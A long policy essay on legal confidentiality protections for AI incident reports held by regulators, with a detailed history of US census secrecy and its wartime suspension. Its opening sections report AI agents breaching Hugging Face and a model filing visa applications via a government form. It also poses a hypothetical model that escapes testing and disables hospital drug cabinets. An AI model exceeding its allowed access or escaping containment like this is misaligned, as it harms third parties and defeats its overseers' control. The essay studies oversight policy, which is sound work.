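# Statutory confidentiality firewalls for data that AI regulators collect

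## What a confidentiality firewall is and what it must withstand

A confidentiality firewall is a set of legal rules that lets one government agency collect data for one purpose and keeps other agencies from using it for their own. Census bureaus and tax authorities have long depended on such rules, because people who expect the police to read a form may not fill it in honestly. The same problem arose for artificial intelligence between 2024 and 2026, when the European Union, California, New York and Illinois passed laws requiring companies that build the most powerful AI models to tell civilian regulators about serious accidents and risks in their systems.

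Critics worry about cases like this one. A company finds that one of its models has escaped from a test environment and got into someone else's computers. The company tells the regulator how this happened, in enough detail for others to guard against it. An intelligence agency then hears of the file and asks for a copy.

Parts of this have already happened. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes how AI agents run by OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after which OpenAI notified EU authorities. California officials said the breach fell below their own reporting threshold. Intelligence officials have also set up their own reporting channel. In October 2026 the developer Anthropic told the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, that a model under test had filed visa applications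 through a live State Department web form. The task force's leaders replied that such notification was "not optional" for any AI company but named no penalty, as Curi, Caputo and Fried reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026). Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is building the labs' reporting system, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

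Each kind of file offers a security agency something different. An incident report explains how a model got past its restraints. If the model used an unrepaired flaw in common software, an agency that breaks into foreign networks could use the same flaw. The logs behind the report may contain customers' conversations, which interest the police. A risk assessment estimates how much a model helps someone attack a network or make a weapon, and a military buyer would like to know which company's model helps most. Reports from employees identify people willing to talk about their employer. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that, in California, staff who work on serious incidents can report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general or to a federal authority and remain protected from retaliation. Regulators may later collect other kinds of files. The advocacy group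 Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). A defense ministry could use those disclosures to judge how fast each company is moving.

### Purpose limitation and four protections

A firewall is based on purpose limitation, the principle that an agency may use data only for the purpose for which it collected it. The confidentiality article of the EU's AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* reproduces, contains a version of this principle. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and they must delete the data once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

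Who can read the data then depends heavily on how broadly lawmakers word the purpose. Suppose the stated purpose of collecting reports is to prevent catastrophes. That clearly covers the regulator's engineers and excludes a tax inspector, but a lawyer for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications, could argue that the NSA prevents catastrophes too. The Super Intelligence Force calls incident notification "a critical national security obligation". If a legislature adopted that wording as a statute's purpose, an intelligence agency could read every file without departing from it.

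Purpose limitation has force only if a statute turns it into rules about particular people and acts. Four protections do this, and people often confuse them: a public-records exemption, a limit on which staff may see a record, a bar on sharing between agencies, and a bar on use by whoever ends up with the record.

A hypothetical report shows how different the demands on a firewall can be. Norwick, a developer, tells a state emergency-services office that a model escaped its test environment through an unpatched flaw in file-transfer software and disabled a hospital's drug cabinets, and that two patients were harmed. Norwick attaches the logs and a note that one of its engineers had switched off an alarm the night before. A journalist and a curious official in the same building want to read the report, the NSA wants details of the software flaw, and a federal prosecutor wants to pursue the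 engineer.

A public-records exemption lets an AI regulator refuse a journalist's request for its data, but it does not restrict what the regulator shares with the rest of the government. The NSA, for example, could ask for the data by letter instead of filing a public-records request. Australian law uses separate provisions for public-records requests and other disclosures by its prudential regulator, which supervises banks and insurers. Mallesons' *Cyber security*, a law firm's note, explains that one provision exempts the regulator's protected documents from freedom-of-information requests and another restricts its officers from producing them to a court.

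Limits on staff access stop unauthorized officials from opening an incident report, but the head of the incident team, who is allowed to open it, can still forward it to the NSA unless another rule forbids that. Access limits are more useful inside an agency that both helps companies and punishes them. Mallesons suggest that such an agency might put an information barrier between the staff who contain a cyberattack and the staff who investigate whether the victim broke the law.

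If the statute also bars sharing between agencies, the head of the team cannot forward the report. But the bar binds the emergency-services office, and Norwick has its own copy. An Australian court ruled on a similar situation in December 2024. After an aircraft crash in 2017, a flying college wrote an incident report and gave it to the Civil Aviation Safety Authority. It then gave a copy to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, whose investigation files are secret by statute. Years later an injured person sued the college, and the plaintiff's lawyers subpoenaed the report from the safety authority and got it. The college argued that the secrecy statute covered the report. In Mallesons' account, the court held that the statute protected the contents only when they were held by the Bureau or by people it had shown them to.

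AI companies may well repeat the college's mistake, or do the same thing on purpose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which the developer xAI reserves the option of giving "appropriate government agencies unredacted versions" of its safety information.

A bar on use is meant to limit what a prosecutor can do with a report even after she has it. Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 includes such a bar, called "limited use". A company under cyberattack can tell the National Cyber Security Coordinator what happened. Other agencies that get the information from the Coordinator may not use it for civil enforcement against the company, and it is inadmissible in most kinds of legal proceedings. But a note to the act excludes information that an agency has "otherwise obtained". In Norwick's case, the prosecutor could not put the report before a court,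 but she could demand the same logs from Norwick and use those. Mallesons think it would be "problematic" for an agency to demand a document it knows about only through the protected channel. No court has ruled on whether an agency could demand the document if it had also read about the incident in the newspaper.

A rule that keeps evidence out of court constrains prosecutors but does less to constrain the NSA, which could use a software flaw to break into a foreign network without ever showing it to a judge. To bind such an agency, the bar has to cover every use, in court or out, and someone has to be able to check compliance.

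### Five ways a firewall gives way

A firewall fails most simply when an agency asks for the data and the holder agrees to share it. If a clause permits a regulator to share data but doesn't require it to, a phone call may be enough. Agencies can also ask the developer directly, and a nominally voluntary request can come with considerable pressure. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that Michael promised to use executive tools, including export controls, against companies that do not cooperate with the government. An executive order of June 2026 puts the NSA in charge of assessing the hacking abilities of commercial models. The order disclaims any power to license models, but the law firm Ropes & Gray expects that companies could come to feel obliged to join a voluntary scheme if most of the industry takes part.

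Compulsory process means a subpoena, warrant or court order that forces the holder of records to hand them over. A promise of confidentiality does not by itself defeat compulsory process, so the statute has to protect the records. Under Australia's transport-safety law, for example, a court cannot make the Bureau's staff disclose restricted information. The June order also sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies exchange information about software flaws, and Ropes & Gray warn participants that someone could later subpoena what they share there.

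Drafting can do least to protect a firewall from a later statute, because no legislature can bind its successors. Congress suspended census secrecy in 1942. It can also remove a protection by letting it expire. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which offers companies legal protection when they share information about cyberattacks, was due to expire in December 2026, as Constantin noted in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026). The month before, Trump's AI task force was discussing how infrastructure operators might describe attacks "without fear of legal consequences", in the words of The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Congress had let the act lapse before, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) traces uncertainty among the industry's information-sharing groups to those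 lapses.

Sometimes the executive reinterprets a statute whose text has not changed. In 2025, the Internal Revenue Service gave immigration authorities taxpayers' addresses based on its own reading of an exception in the tax-secrecy law. Reinterpretation is harder to see than a new statute, which is public, or a subpoena, which gives the holder of the data a chance to object. The new reading may remain in an internal memorandum until somebody leaks it or sues.

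Aggregates, such as totals and summaries, can also reveal individuals even when they contain no names. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) envisages a reporting system that may summarize common incidents and share the summaries with enforcement agencies, other agencies, industry or the public. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that categories must be fine enough to tell incidents apart, but a rare combination of categories can point to a single reporter, so each category needs enough reports in it. For AI, there may be too few companies for any choice of categories to work. In January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known developers above California's computing threshold, and only one that also met the revenue test for a "large" developer. A summary stating that a large developer had lost control of a model would have identified the company to anyone who knew that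 count.

### The argument and the reply

The argument that civilian oversight of AI hands security agencies a ready tool has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI safety laws make developers write down, in one place, what their models can do, how the controls failed and who was involved.
2. Security agencies want this information and would find it slow or costly to gather for themselves.
3. A civilian regulator will give way when a security agency presses it.
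4. The security agency will then use the file for surveillance, prosecution or weapons work, and outsiders will be unable to tell.
5. So a legislature that builds civilian oversight of AI also builds a tool for security agencies.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that a candid report shows what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which could be as useful to a prosecutor as to a safety researcher. De Mello Barreto, in a commentary on proposals for mandatory monitoring and reporting of AI misuse, raises the constitutional concern that people may reasonably expect to use these tools without government surveillance. Guariglia (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote in a June statement that the government's secrecy about its AI systems keeps plaintiffs from challenging their use for surveillance.

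People who want AI to be safer tend to count sharing information as a virtue, which lends some unintended support to the claim that regulators will give way. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades governance arrangements, includes formal channels for passing incident information between institutions among its criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave xAI extra credit for being ready to share information with law enforcement. There are good reasons to favor sharing, since an agency that never hears of a flaw cannot help repair it. But a regulator that refuses to give the NSA a file will be acting against much of the advice it has received.

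The premise about cost looks weaker than it did a year ago. The intelligence director's task force demands reports directly, so the regulator's copy is less useful to the agencies than it would be if it were the only one. It is probably still of some use, because a company that faces legal penalties for false statements may tell the regulator things that it would leave out of a report to a task force with no stated penalties.

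The reply is that statutory confidentiality breaks the chain at the point where the regulator is supposed to give way:

1. A statute can forbid the regulator to share a report and forbid any recipient to use it for other ends.
2. Officials obey a clear prohibition when breaking it carries a penalty.
3. The government has its own reason to keep the promise, because companies that expect betrayal stop reporting candidly.
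4. So a legislature can have the oversight without the tool.

Australia legislated on roughly this theory. Its Department of Home Affairs told a parliamentary inquiry that some companies under cyberattack routinely brought lawyers to their dealings with the government because they feared regulators would obtain what they said. The limited-use rules were meant to address this fear. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar approach, which ITPro describes in *NCSC will no longer flag security breaches to data regulator*.

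Both of these firewalls, however, shield from regulators what a company tells an intelligence agency, which is the reverse of the protection needed here. The British centre is part of GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency, and the Australian rules also cover what companies tell the Australian Signals Directorate, GCHQ's counterpart there. The examples are decent evidence that governments will restrain a regulator to keep companies talking. They don't show whether a government will restrain its intelligence agencies to protect a regulator's files, where the incentives are different.

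The relevant American precedent, the Privacy Act of 1974, is not encouraging. Tech Policy Press' *The AI State is a Surveillance State* says the act put firewalls between federal agencies, but that by 2025 the government was well on its way to consolidating the data.

The two sides disagree most about whether officials obey a clear prohibition when the pressure is greatest. Settling this requires evidence of what officials did in wartime, after a terrorist attack or during a deportation campaign, which statutes cannot provide. The history of American census, statistical and tax records includes all three situations.

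### Six questions for every case

The cases differ in century and subject, so a comparison needs the same questions for each.

1. Who holds the data? A holder with no power to punish has less use for a report and may attract franker ones. American pilots report near misses to NASA, which does not license or discipline them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulator as one of the main decisions in designing such a system.
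2. For what uses? A short list of permitted uses gives officials less room than a general phrase such as "public safety".
3. Who may receive the data, and on what showing? The showing is what the requester has to prove, and to whom. A letter from a department head is a low one, and evidence of a crime put before a judge is a high one.
4. Does the protection resist compulsory process? If the statute is silent, a court may order what the regulator has refused.
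5. Do the limits follow the copy? The flying college lost on this point. A rule that binds only the first holder ends when the file leaves the building, and it never reaches the developer's own copy.
6. Who can detect a breach, and who can punish it? Detection requires a record of who opened the file, and someone outside the agency with the right to inspect that record. Punishment requires a penalty, and a prosecutor or plaintiff willing to pursue it. When the offender is another arm of the same government, the prosecutor may work for the people who asked for the file.

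## Census records in the Second World War

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Census Bureau held production figures for individual factories and the names, addresses, ages and race of the people it had counted in 1940. A 1929 statute kept these records from the rest of the government. Congress suspended that protection less than four months later. Among officials, the Bureau's own director pressed hardest for the suspension. Most of the evidence comes from archival work by the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer, including their *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (2009).

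### The law before the war

American law protected businesses' census answers before it protected individuals'. For the 1910 census, Congress limited factory returns to statistical uses and let only sworn census employees read them. Individuals had only a proclamation from President Taft, in which he said that the census had nothing to do with taxation, army service or the enforcement of any law, and that answering could not harm anyone.

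In the First World War, the U.S. Census Bureau gave the Justice Department and local draft boards many transcripts of individuals' 1910 census answers, especially when police had arrested a man for draft evasion. *Census Confidentiality and Privacy*, the Bureau's official history, reports that the Solicitor General allowed the practice in June 1917 because he did not see that giving out names and ages for this purpose would harm anyone. Anderson and Seltzer report that Wilson administration officials also argued that Taft's proclamation lacked the force of law. A later census director put the number of young men affected at several hundred.

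The Census Bureau continued to share personal information with other agencies after the First World War. In 1920 the Justice Department asked census officials in Toledo, Ohio, about the citizenship of people in deportation cases, and the government's lawyers again left the decision to the Bureau's director. In 1922 the director admitted that the Bureau regularly gave tax officials the ages of children so that they could tax firms employing child labor. Elsewhere in the government, confidentiality could depend on an official's willingness to resist. When a congressional committee threatened to subpoena carmakers' figures from Ethelbert Stewart, the Commissioner of Labor Statistics, he replied, "You do, and I'll burn them first," according to a colleague's later account.

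The 1929 act gave individuals the protection that businesses already had. It also barred anyone who held census information from using it "to the detriment of the person or persons to whom such information relates". The following year, the Women's Bureau of the Labor Department asked for the names, addresses and occupations of women living in Rochester, New York. The Attorney General ruled that the Census Bureau could refuse. The act was a strong firewall on use and recipients because it permitted only one purpose and one class of readers.

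### How Congress came to suspend it

The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, soon complained that under the new rules the Census Bureau had flatly refused numerous requests for information about people under investigation, one of them a Japanese American. In late 1939 the Justice Department and the military intelligence services drafted an amendment to open individual census reports to the FBI and to army and navy intelligence. The Attorney General or a service secretary would have needed only to think that access would serve the public welfare. William Lane Austin, the census director, led the opposition, and the administration dropped the draft in early 1940 because it might have discouraged people from answering the coming census and looked unwise in an election year, according to Anderson and Seltzer's 2006 article *Discussion*.

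The Census Bureau refused the FBI's request for census records, and the FBI tried to change the law. This is good evidence that officials obey a clear prohibition.

In early 1941, with the election over, the administration forced Austin to retire and replaced him as director with J. C. Capt, who had handled political appointments for the 1940 census. Within days Capt was working to revive the amendment. His version would have let the government use individual reports for the "national defense program" under rules that the Secretary of Commerce would write and the president would approve. The Senate passed it in August 1941, but a suspicious House committee did not act on it.

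A few days after Pearl Harbor, Capt proposed an executive order to get around the statute, but that failed too. The director of the Bureau of the Budget then refused to include the repeal in the administration's draft of the Second War Powers bill, a collection of emergency measures. In February 1942, Capt arranged for the Commerce Secretary, Jesse Jones, to propose it as an amendment in a letter to the House Judiciary Committee. The *New York Times* reported that officials wanted the data to help find people of Japanese descent who had eluded evacuation orders. The bill became law on 27 March.

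The provision, section 1402, applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Without a judge's approval, the Secretary of Commerce could give any record his department held to any agency whose head requested it in writing "for use in connection with the conduct of the war". The provision covered records held "now or hereafter", including answers that people had given in 1940 under a promise of secrecy.

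An executive order in May required agencies that wanted data "of a statistical character" to send a copy of the request to the Budget Bureau's statistical office. Agencies that wanted a named person's record for an investigation did not have to do this, so the most sensitive requests received less outside scrutiny.

Section 1402 lapsed at the end of March 1947, along with many other wartime powers, and the 1929 rules came back into force. They had some effect later that year, when the Munitions Board asked for factory data and the departments eventually agreed that the Bureau would first have to get the consent of the firms and individuals concerned.

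### Tabulations that named nobody

The Census Bureau's best-known wartime disclosures contained no names, but they helped the army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. In November 1941, before the United States entered the war, John Franklin Carter, an adviser to President Roosevelt, had already asked for a count of people of Japanese descent "right down to counties" (memo quoted in Anderson and Seltzer, *Before Pearl Harbor*, 2023).

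Early in 1942, U.S. Census Bureau statistician Calvert Dedrick went to California to help the army. He obtained a duplicate set of punch cards on Japanese Americans and had them tabulated quickly, for areas as small as census tracts and city blocks. In a 1980 memo that the Bureau reproduces, its director Vincent Barabba cited a government report that called the 1940 census the most important single source of information for the evacuation. Barabba added that the Bureau published virtually all of these figures in 1943, but the published tables he described went down only to counties, which would make them much less useful for finding people's homes.

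Kenneth Prewitt, who ran the Bureau from 1998 to 2001, explained in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that the figures did not identify anyone but showed which blocks to go to. Anderson and Seltzer call such figures "meso data". They fall between individual records, which confidentiality laws usually protect, and large totals, which are usually safe to publish. A count for one block can serve much the same purpose as a list of names if the people using it can go door to door.

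Hermann Habermann, a deputy director of the Bureau, later said that the government of 1942 understood the removal to be for the common good. Anderson and Seltzer point out that people inside that government disagreed. Hoover, whose agency had wanted the census records, thought that nobody had made the security case for mass evacuation. In the 1980s, a federal commission concluded that race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership had caused the removal.

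### The list of names

On 4 August 1943, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the Commerce Department for census information on people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. He wanted it for the Treasury's Secret Service, which was investigating reported threats against Roosevelt. The Census Bureau delivered a list in seven days, according to Fordham University, where Seltzer worked. The list gave each person's name, address, age, sex, citizenship and occupation, The Honolulu Advertiser reported. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that it had 79 names, while the New York Sun reported 76.

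Nobody has found a similar list for the West Coast, but the Washington list shows that the Bureau was willing to pick out named individuals by ancestry for a criminal investigation and could do it within a week.

Fordham University notes that the Census Bureau also disclosed data about other individuals during the war. After years of refusals, the FBI could now apply for records like any other agency. It needed a letter from the head of its department, but no evidence against the person concerned.

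### Business records for war planners

The closest parallel for AI companies is probably what happened to business records. A factory's census return, like a developer's incident report, described what a company could make and how it operated. Both competitors and a government mobilizing for war would have wanted to see it.

Anderson and Seltzer documented nine requests for business data under section 1402.

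| Date | Agency | Material requested |
|---|---|---|
| August 1942 | War Production Board | Confidential industrial and economic information |
| February 1943 | Agriculture Department, food distribution | Mailing lists |
| February 1943 | Office of Price Administration | Mailing lists from the 1939 retail census |
| February–March 1943 | Treasury Department | Retailers' names and addresses, for a war-bond drive |
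| April 1944 | Defense Plants Corporation | Output of certain chemicals, plant by plant |
| March 1945 | Tennessee Valley Authority | Output of superphosphate, a fertilizer |
| April 1945 | Agriculture Department, economics bureau | Large farms, with operators' names and addresses |
| August 1945 | Labor Department | A list of all manufacturing establishments in 1939 |
| November 1945 | Civilian Production Administration | Data from the 1939 census of manufactures |

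The true number was far higher. In August 1942 Stuart Rice, who ran the Budget Bureau's statistical office, wrote to three agencies to complain that they had not sent him copies of their requests. He listed 31 requests made over about three months. Anderson and Seltzer estimate that, at that rate, agencies would have made some 600 requests for business data while the section was in force.

The documented requests also show how broadly "the conduct of the war" could be interpreted. Chemical output by plant was of obvious military interest, but the Treasury wanted shopkeepers' addresses so it could mail them posters advertising war bonds. In late November 1945, almost three months after Japan's formal surrender, the Civilian Production Administration arranged to keep receiving confidential data.

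The Commerce Department approved requests almost automatically. When the War Production Board asked in August 1942, a Commerce official forwarded the letter to Capt "for appropriate action" three days before the department signed its acceptance. The department did ask the Agriculture Department to keep its mailing lists strictly confidential, and the War Production Board offered to follow any restrictions that Commerce imposed. Officials made these promises in letters to each other, and the firms concerned had no part in them.

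Of the nine requests, only the Tennessee Valley Authority's failed. A trade association had privately collected much of the fertilizer data. Commerce was willing to hand over the Bureau's own figures but feared "severe criticism from the Industry" if it passed on the association's, and the Authority withdrew its request. The law had little to do with this outcome. The case gives some support to the idea that a government keeps its confidentiality promises so that companies will keep supplying data. But that incentive protected only data that companies could stop supplying, not data they had already given to the census.

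Businesses seem to have accepted the disclosures for war planning, but in November 1942 an executive at a maker of electrical heating equipment told the Budget Bureau that many businessmen had "grave doubt" about how confidentially the government handled their reports. Many believed that financial reports sent to the Treasury reached the Labor Department.

The following month Congress passed a second law, the Federal Reports Act, which did not expire with the war. It let the Budget Bureau's director require one agency to share information with another. It was stricter than section 1402 in one respect, because the penalties for unlawful disclosure also applied to the receiving agency's staff. But it allowed agencies to share confidential data if the recipient had authority, backed by criminal penalties, to collect the same information itself. Statisticians understood this as a way to spare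 companies from filling in the same form twice.

By 1945 the Justice Department was asking the War Production Board and the Bureau of Mines for individual oil companies' data, which it meant to give to its antitrust prosecutors. The exception had been written to save paperwork, but it gave prosecutors an argument for reading companies' confidential returns. Both agencies were inclined to refuse. Clem Linnenberg, an official in Rice's office, concluded that the office could neither order the transfer nor forbid it. He suggested trying persuasion, on the ground that the transfer would involve "bad faith on the part of the Government".

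### How the evidence came to light

For decades the Bureau described its wartime record as a success for confidentiality. A 1988 publication said that the law let no employee reveal identifiable information, so the War Department "could not obtain their names and addresses from the 1940 census". It omitted that Congress had suspended the law. Government statisticians seem to have lost track of the disclosures. In 1975 Joseph Duncan, a senior statistics official in the Office of Management and Budget, told colleagues that he knew of no breach of confidentiality by federal statisticians.

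Seltzer and Anderson presented a paper to the Population Association of America in March 2000. The paper described the small-area tabulations and offered what Anderson later called "suggestive but not very conclusive evidence" that the Bureau had also released individual records. Prewitt, then the director, emailed his staff during the conference. He apologized for the Bureau's part in the internment and conceded that it had obscured its role for years, but left open whether it had broken the law on individual records.

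Six years later the question was still open. Newer tabulations on Arab Americans had prompted an exchange in which Habermann wrote, in *Rejoinder*, that research in army files and other records had found no evidence of an illegal disclosure. He asked Anderson and Seltzer for any concrete evidence they had. They published the Washington list in 2007.

They had found it by tracing the route such requests took. Requests under section 1402 went to the Secretary of Commerce, whose chief clerk handled letters between departments. The clerk's files, now in the National Archives, contained copies of Morgenthau's correspondence. The Bureau had no record of the request, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*.

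The gap has several causes. Commerce normally returned supporting papers to the Bureau after signing a letter, but Anderson and Seltzer could not find them in the Bureau's archived records. As disclosures became routine, agencies often contacted census officials directly instead of going through the Secretary. The reports to the Budget Bureau might have provided an independent record, but Anderson and Seltzer found only one of them.

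The Census Bureau's own files contained two documents from December 1942 that listed work done for the war agencies, including disclosures of individual records about both people and businesses. Charles Louis Kincannon, the Bureau's director from 2002 to 2008, pointed to them in *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer* (2009), where he objected to any suggestion of a cover-up and blamed poorly organized records. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Anderson and Seltzer welcomed his comment as the first clear acknowledgment by a senior Bureau official that such records existed, and noted that they had cited one of the documents in 2000.

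The names on the Washington list stayed in the chief clerk's files for more than sixty years before anyone outside the government could show what the Census Bureau had done. Bad filing may well explain more of that delay than concealment does, though the cause made no difference to the people on the list.

### Whether the disclosures were lawful

Disclosing the Washington list was probably legal. Section 1402 overrode the 1929 act, and Morgenthau, as head of the Treasury, requested the list in writing. Anderson and Seltzer concluded that the Bureau broke no law, Fordham University reported. A lawyer for someone on the list could have argued that a Secret Service investigation had little to do with the conduct of the war, but that would have been hard to prove when the investigation concerned a wartime threat to the commander-in-chief. People on the list also could not have challenged it without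 knowing it existed.

The legality of releasing the war-bond lists to the Treasury is more doubtful. The statute required a written request from the head of an agency, but a subordinate official wrote first. On 27 February 1943 the Commerce Department told him to get a letter from Treasury Secretary Morgenthau, but said that it was already forwarding the lists "to avoid delays". Morgenthau's letter is dated 16 March. The war-bond posters harmed nobody, but the written request was the main formal safeguard that Congress had left in place.

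The legality of the West Coast tabulations is harder to judge, because some of the work came before the Second War Powers Act, under which the Honolulu Advertiser described them as legal. The Bureau's advisory committee was already discussing the release of tract data to military intelligence in January 1942. At that meeting Capt acknowledged that the law required him to keep individual information confidential, then said that if the defense authorities wanted the names of missing Japanese, he "would give them further means of checking individuals". On 21 March, six days before the act became law, he telegraphed Dedrick to do his work "without being hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices".

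Anything the Bureau released before 27 March must therefore be judged under the 1929 act. The tables identified no individual, which supports the Bureau. But the act also barred uses of census information to the detriment of the people it related to, and forced removal from one's home is clearly a detriment. The Bureau could answer that a block total relates to no particular person, but that reading would make the detriment rule nearly useless against the kind of data that did the most damage. Prewitt thought the Bureau should be presumed innocent of illegally revealing individual records, but said that even proof of its innocence would not excuse the tabulations.

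If most of the disclosures were lawful, the Bureau's defenders can say that it obeyed the law, but they cannot claim that the law protected anyone. Habermann wrote that the Bureau did not violate the confidentiality provisions of the census law. Anderson and Seltzer called this "technically correct but misleading", because Congress had changed those provisions to permit the disclosures.

The prohibition kept the FBI out of the 1940 records for about two years and forced the people who wanted them to argue their case in Congress, where newspapers could report it. A similar delay could matter a lot to an AI company, because a flaw in its software may be repaired within weeks and its assessment of a model may be out of date within a year, whereas a person's ancestry does not change. But once the country was at war, Congress took less than four months to pass a new law. That law applied to records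 that already existed, so the surest protection against such a law is to delete the records before it passes.

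## Census secrecy against surveillance powers since 1947

The secrecy rules that came back into force in 1947 are still the law, with some changes. Congress moved them into Title 13 of the US Code in 1954 and has not suspended them since. The challenges to them have come from agencies that read the text narrowly and from surveillance laws worded so broadly that they might cover census records without mentioning them.

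### What Title 13 forbids

Section 9 limits what Commerce Department staff may do with census answers. Section 8 covers the copies and tables the department may release, and section 214 sets the penalties. The table below follows the wording of the U.S. Code's *Title 13* and, for section 214, the summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025).

| Provision | Rule | Whom it binds |
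|---|---|---|
| 9(a)(1) | Use the information only for the statistical purposes for which people supplied it | Commerce Department staff and local officials who check address lists |
| 9(a)(2) | Publish nothing that lets a reader identify one person's or establishment's data | The same people |
| 9(a)(3) | Let only sworn officers and employees examine individual reports | The same people |
| 9(a), last two sentences | Do not demand a respondent's own copy of a census report; the copy is immune from legal process, and nobody may use it in a proceeding without consent | Federal agencies, courts and litigants |
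| 8(b) | Make tables for other agencies only if they do not disclose any respondent's answers | The Secretary of Commerce |
| 8(c) | Do not use information released under section 8 to the detriment of the people it relates to | Anyone who receives it |
| 214 | Up to five years in prison, a $5,000 fine, or both, for wrongful disclosure | Present and former sworn staff and local officials |

"Statistical purposes" means describing or analyzing groups without identifying their members. The definition excludes an agent's request for one man's address in order to arrest him, but it covers an agency's request for the number of Syrians living in a postal district, whatever the agency plans to do with the number.

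Sworn staff need not be on the Bureau's payroll. The Secretary may take on temporary staff from other federal, state or local agencies and from private organizations, provided they swear to comply with section 9. Outside researchers can also qualify, after a background check, fingerprinting and an application that usually takes three to six months. In principle, someone from a security agency could also take the oath, but only to do census work, and they would risk prison if they took the answers back to their own agency.

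The rule against detriment is the one most likely to matter once a table leaves the Bureau, because it binds whoever receives the information. But it covers only what the Secretary releases under section 8, namely copies of people's own answers and tables about groups. It also has no penalty of its own. Section 214 punishes people who swore an oath to the Bureau or served as its local contacts, so an immigration officer who misused a table would commit no crime under that section.

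### A company's own copy

Congress added the last two sentences of section 9(a) because the St. Regis Paper Company lost a case over its copies of census reports. In the late 1950s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating whether St. Regis had broken antitrust law by buying other firms. It ordered the company to produce, among other things, its file copies of the reports it had sent to the Census Bureau. St. Regis refused. The Bureau had promised on its form that the report "cannot be used for purposes of taxation, investigation or regulation", and the company's duplicate was marked "Keep this copy for your files".

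An appeals court in Chicago had recently accepted the same argument from another company, reasoning that the FTC should not get indirectly what it could not get directly. Within the government, the Commerce Department, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of the Budget thought the copies were protected, while the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers wanted them. The Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, told the justices that on balance the copies were protected.

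In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that a company's own copies of its census reports were not protected from compelled disclosure. Justice Clark's majority opinion read section 9 of the census statute as restricting the officials who receive the reports, not as making the information itself secret. Neither a presidential proclamation nor a statement printed on the census form could extend that protection. Clark compared census reports with tax returns, which the tax authorities must keep confidential but which a court can usually order the taxpayer to produce. He also pointed out that when Congress wanted to protect a report, it did so expressly, as when it barred the use of railroad and truck operators' accident reports in lawsuits for damages. He added that the Federal Trade Commission could have made St. Regis supply the same facts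 from its own books.

Justice Black, dissenting, accused the majority of "picayunish haggling" over the scope of a promise. The form had ruled out use for taxation, investigation or regulation. The Census Bureau does none of those things, so Black thought the promise could only have been about the rest of the government. He better explained what a businessman would have understood, but Clark's reading of the text is hard to fault. Under that reading, St. Regis had to hand over its documents and pay $100 for every day it had failed to comply with the FTC's orders, or about $57,000 by the Court's dates.

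Congress held hearings the following summer, recorded in the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service's *Confidentiality of Census Reports* (1962). Commerce Secretary Luther Hodges wrote that some companies had destroyed their file copies after the ruling and that responses to the Bureau's surveys had deteriorated. Companies without old copies found it harder to report consistently from one survey to the next. Hodges argued that regulators had gained little, since there was often no copy left to subpoena.

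The FTC's chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, opposed the bills. The Commission had sent out well over 100 requests that let companies hand over census copies in place of fresh figures, and a quick check found no company that had objected. He suggested that if the copies were the problem, the Bureau could stop telling companies to keep them and lend back the old reports when it ran a new survey. The lack of objections is weaker evidence than it looks, because those companies, unlike St. Regis, could choose whether to hand over their copies.

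The administration supported a narrow fix. Some of the bills would have protected "information, reports, and other data" that a company retained, and both Commerce and the Budget Bureau asked Congress to replace those words with "census reports". The Budget Bureau warned that the administration would strongly oppose protecting anything beyond the company's file copy of its census report. Congress followed this advice in the amendment of October 1962, which stops an agency from demanding the copy but not from asking the company the same questions.

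Hodges explained why companies would value even this limited protection. Their accounts did not always match the Bureau's categories, so they filled in the forms partly with estimates, often prepared by junior staff without a lawyer's review. They did not want to defend those estimates in an antitrust case. An AI company's incident report is likely to contain similar material, such as an engineer's early guess about why a control failed. If a statute gave Norwick's report the protection of the 1962 amendment, a prosecutor could still demand the underlying logs and question the engineer who switched off the alarm, but she could not base her case on the company's first attempt to explain what happened.

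In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court read the protection for the Bureau's own files much more broadly. Essex County in New Jersey and the city of Denver believed that the 1980 census had missed some of their residents by recording occupied homes as vacant, and they sued for the Bureau's address lists to check. The Court unanimously refused both. It held that Sections 8 and 9 protect raw data as well as people's identities, whether the data is sought under the Freedom of Information Act or as evidence in a lawsuit. The lists were protected even though the local governments wanted them only for statistics, and even though a judge in Denver had ordered the removal of names and an oath of secrecy for city staff. *Baldrige* is the strongest judicial support that census secrecy has, but the dispute was over local population counts, and the Court did not have to weigh secrecy against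 a claim of national security.

### Later laws that do not mention the census

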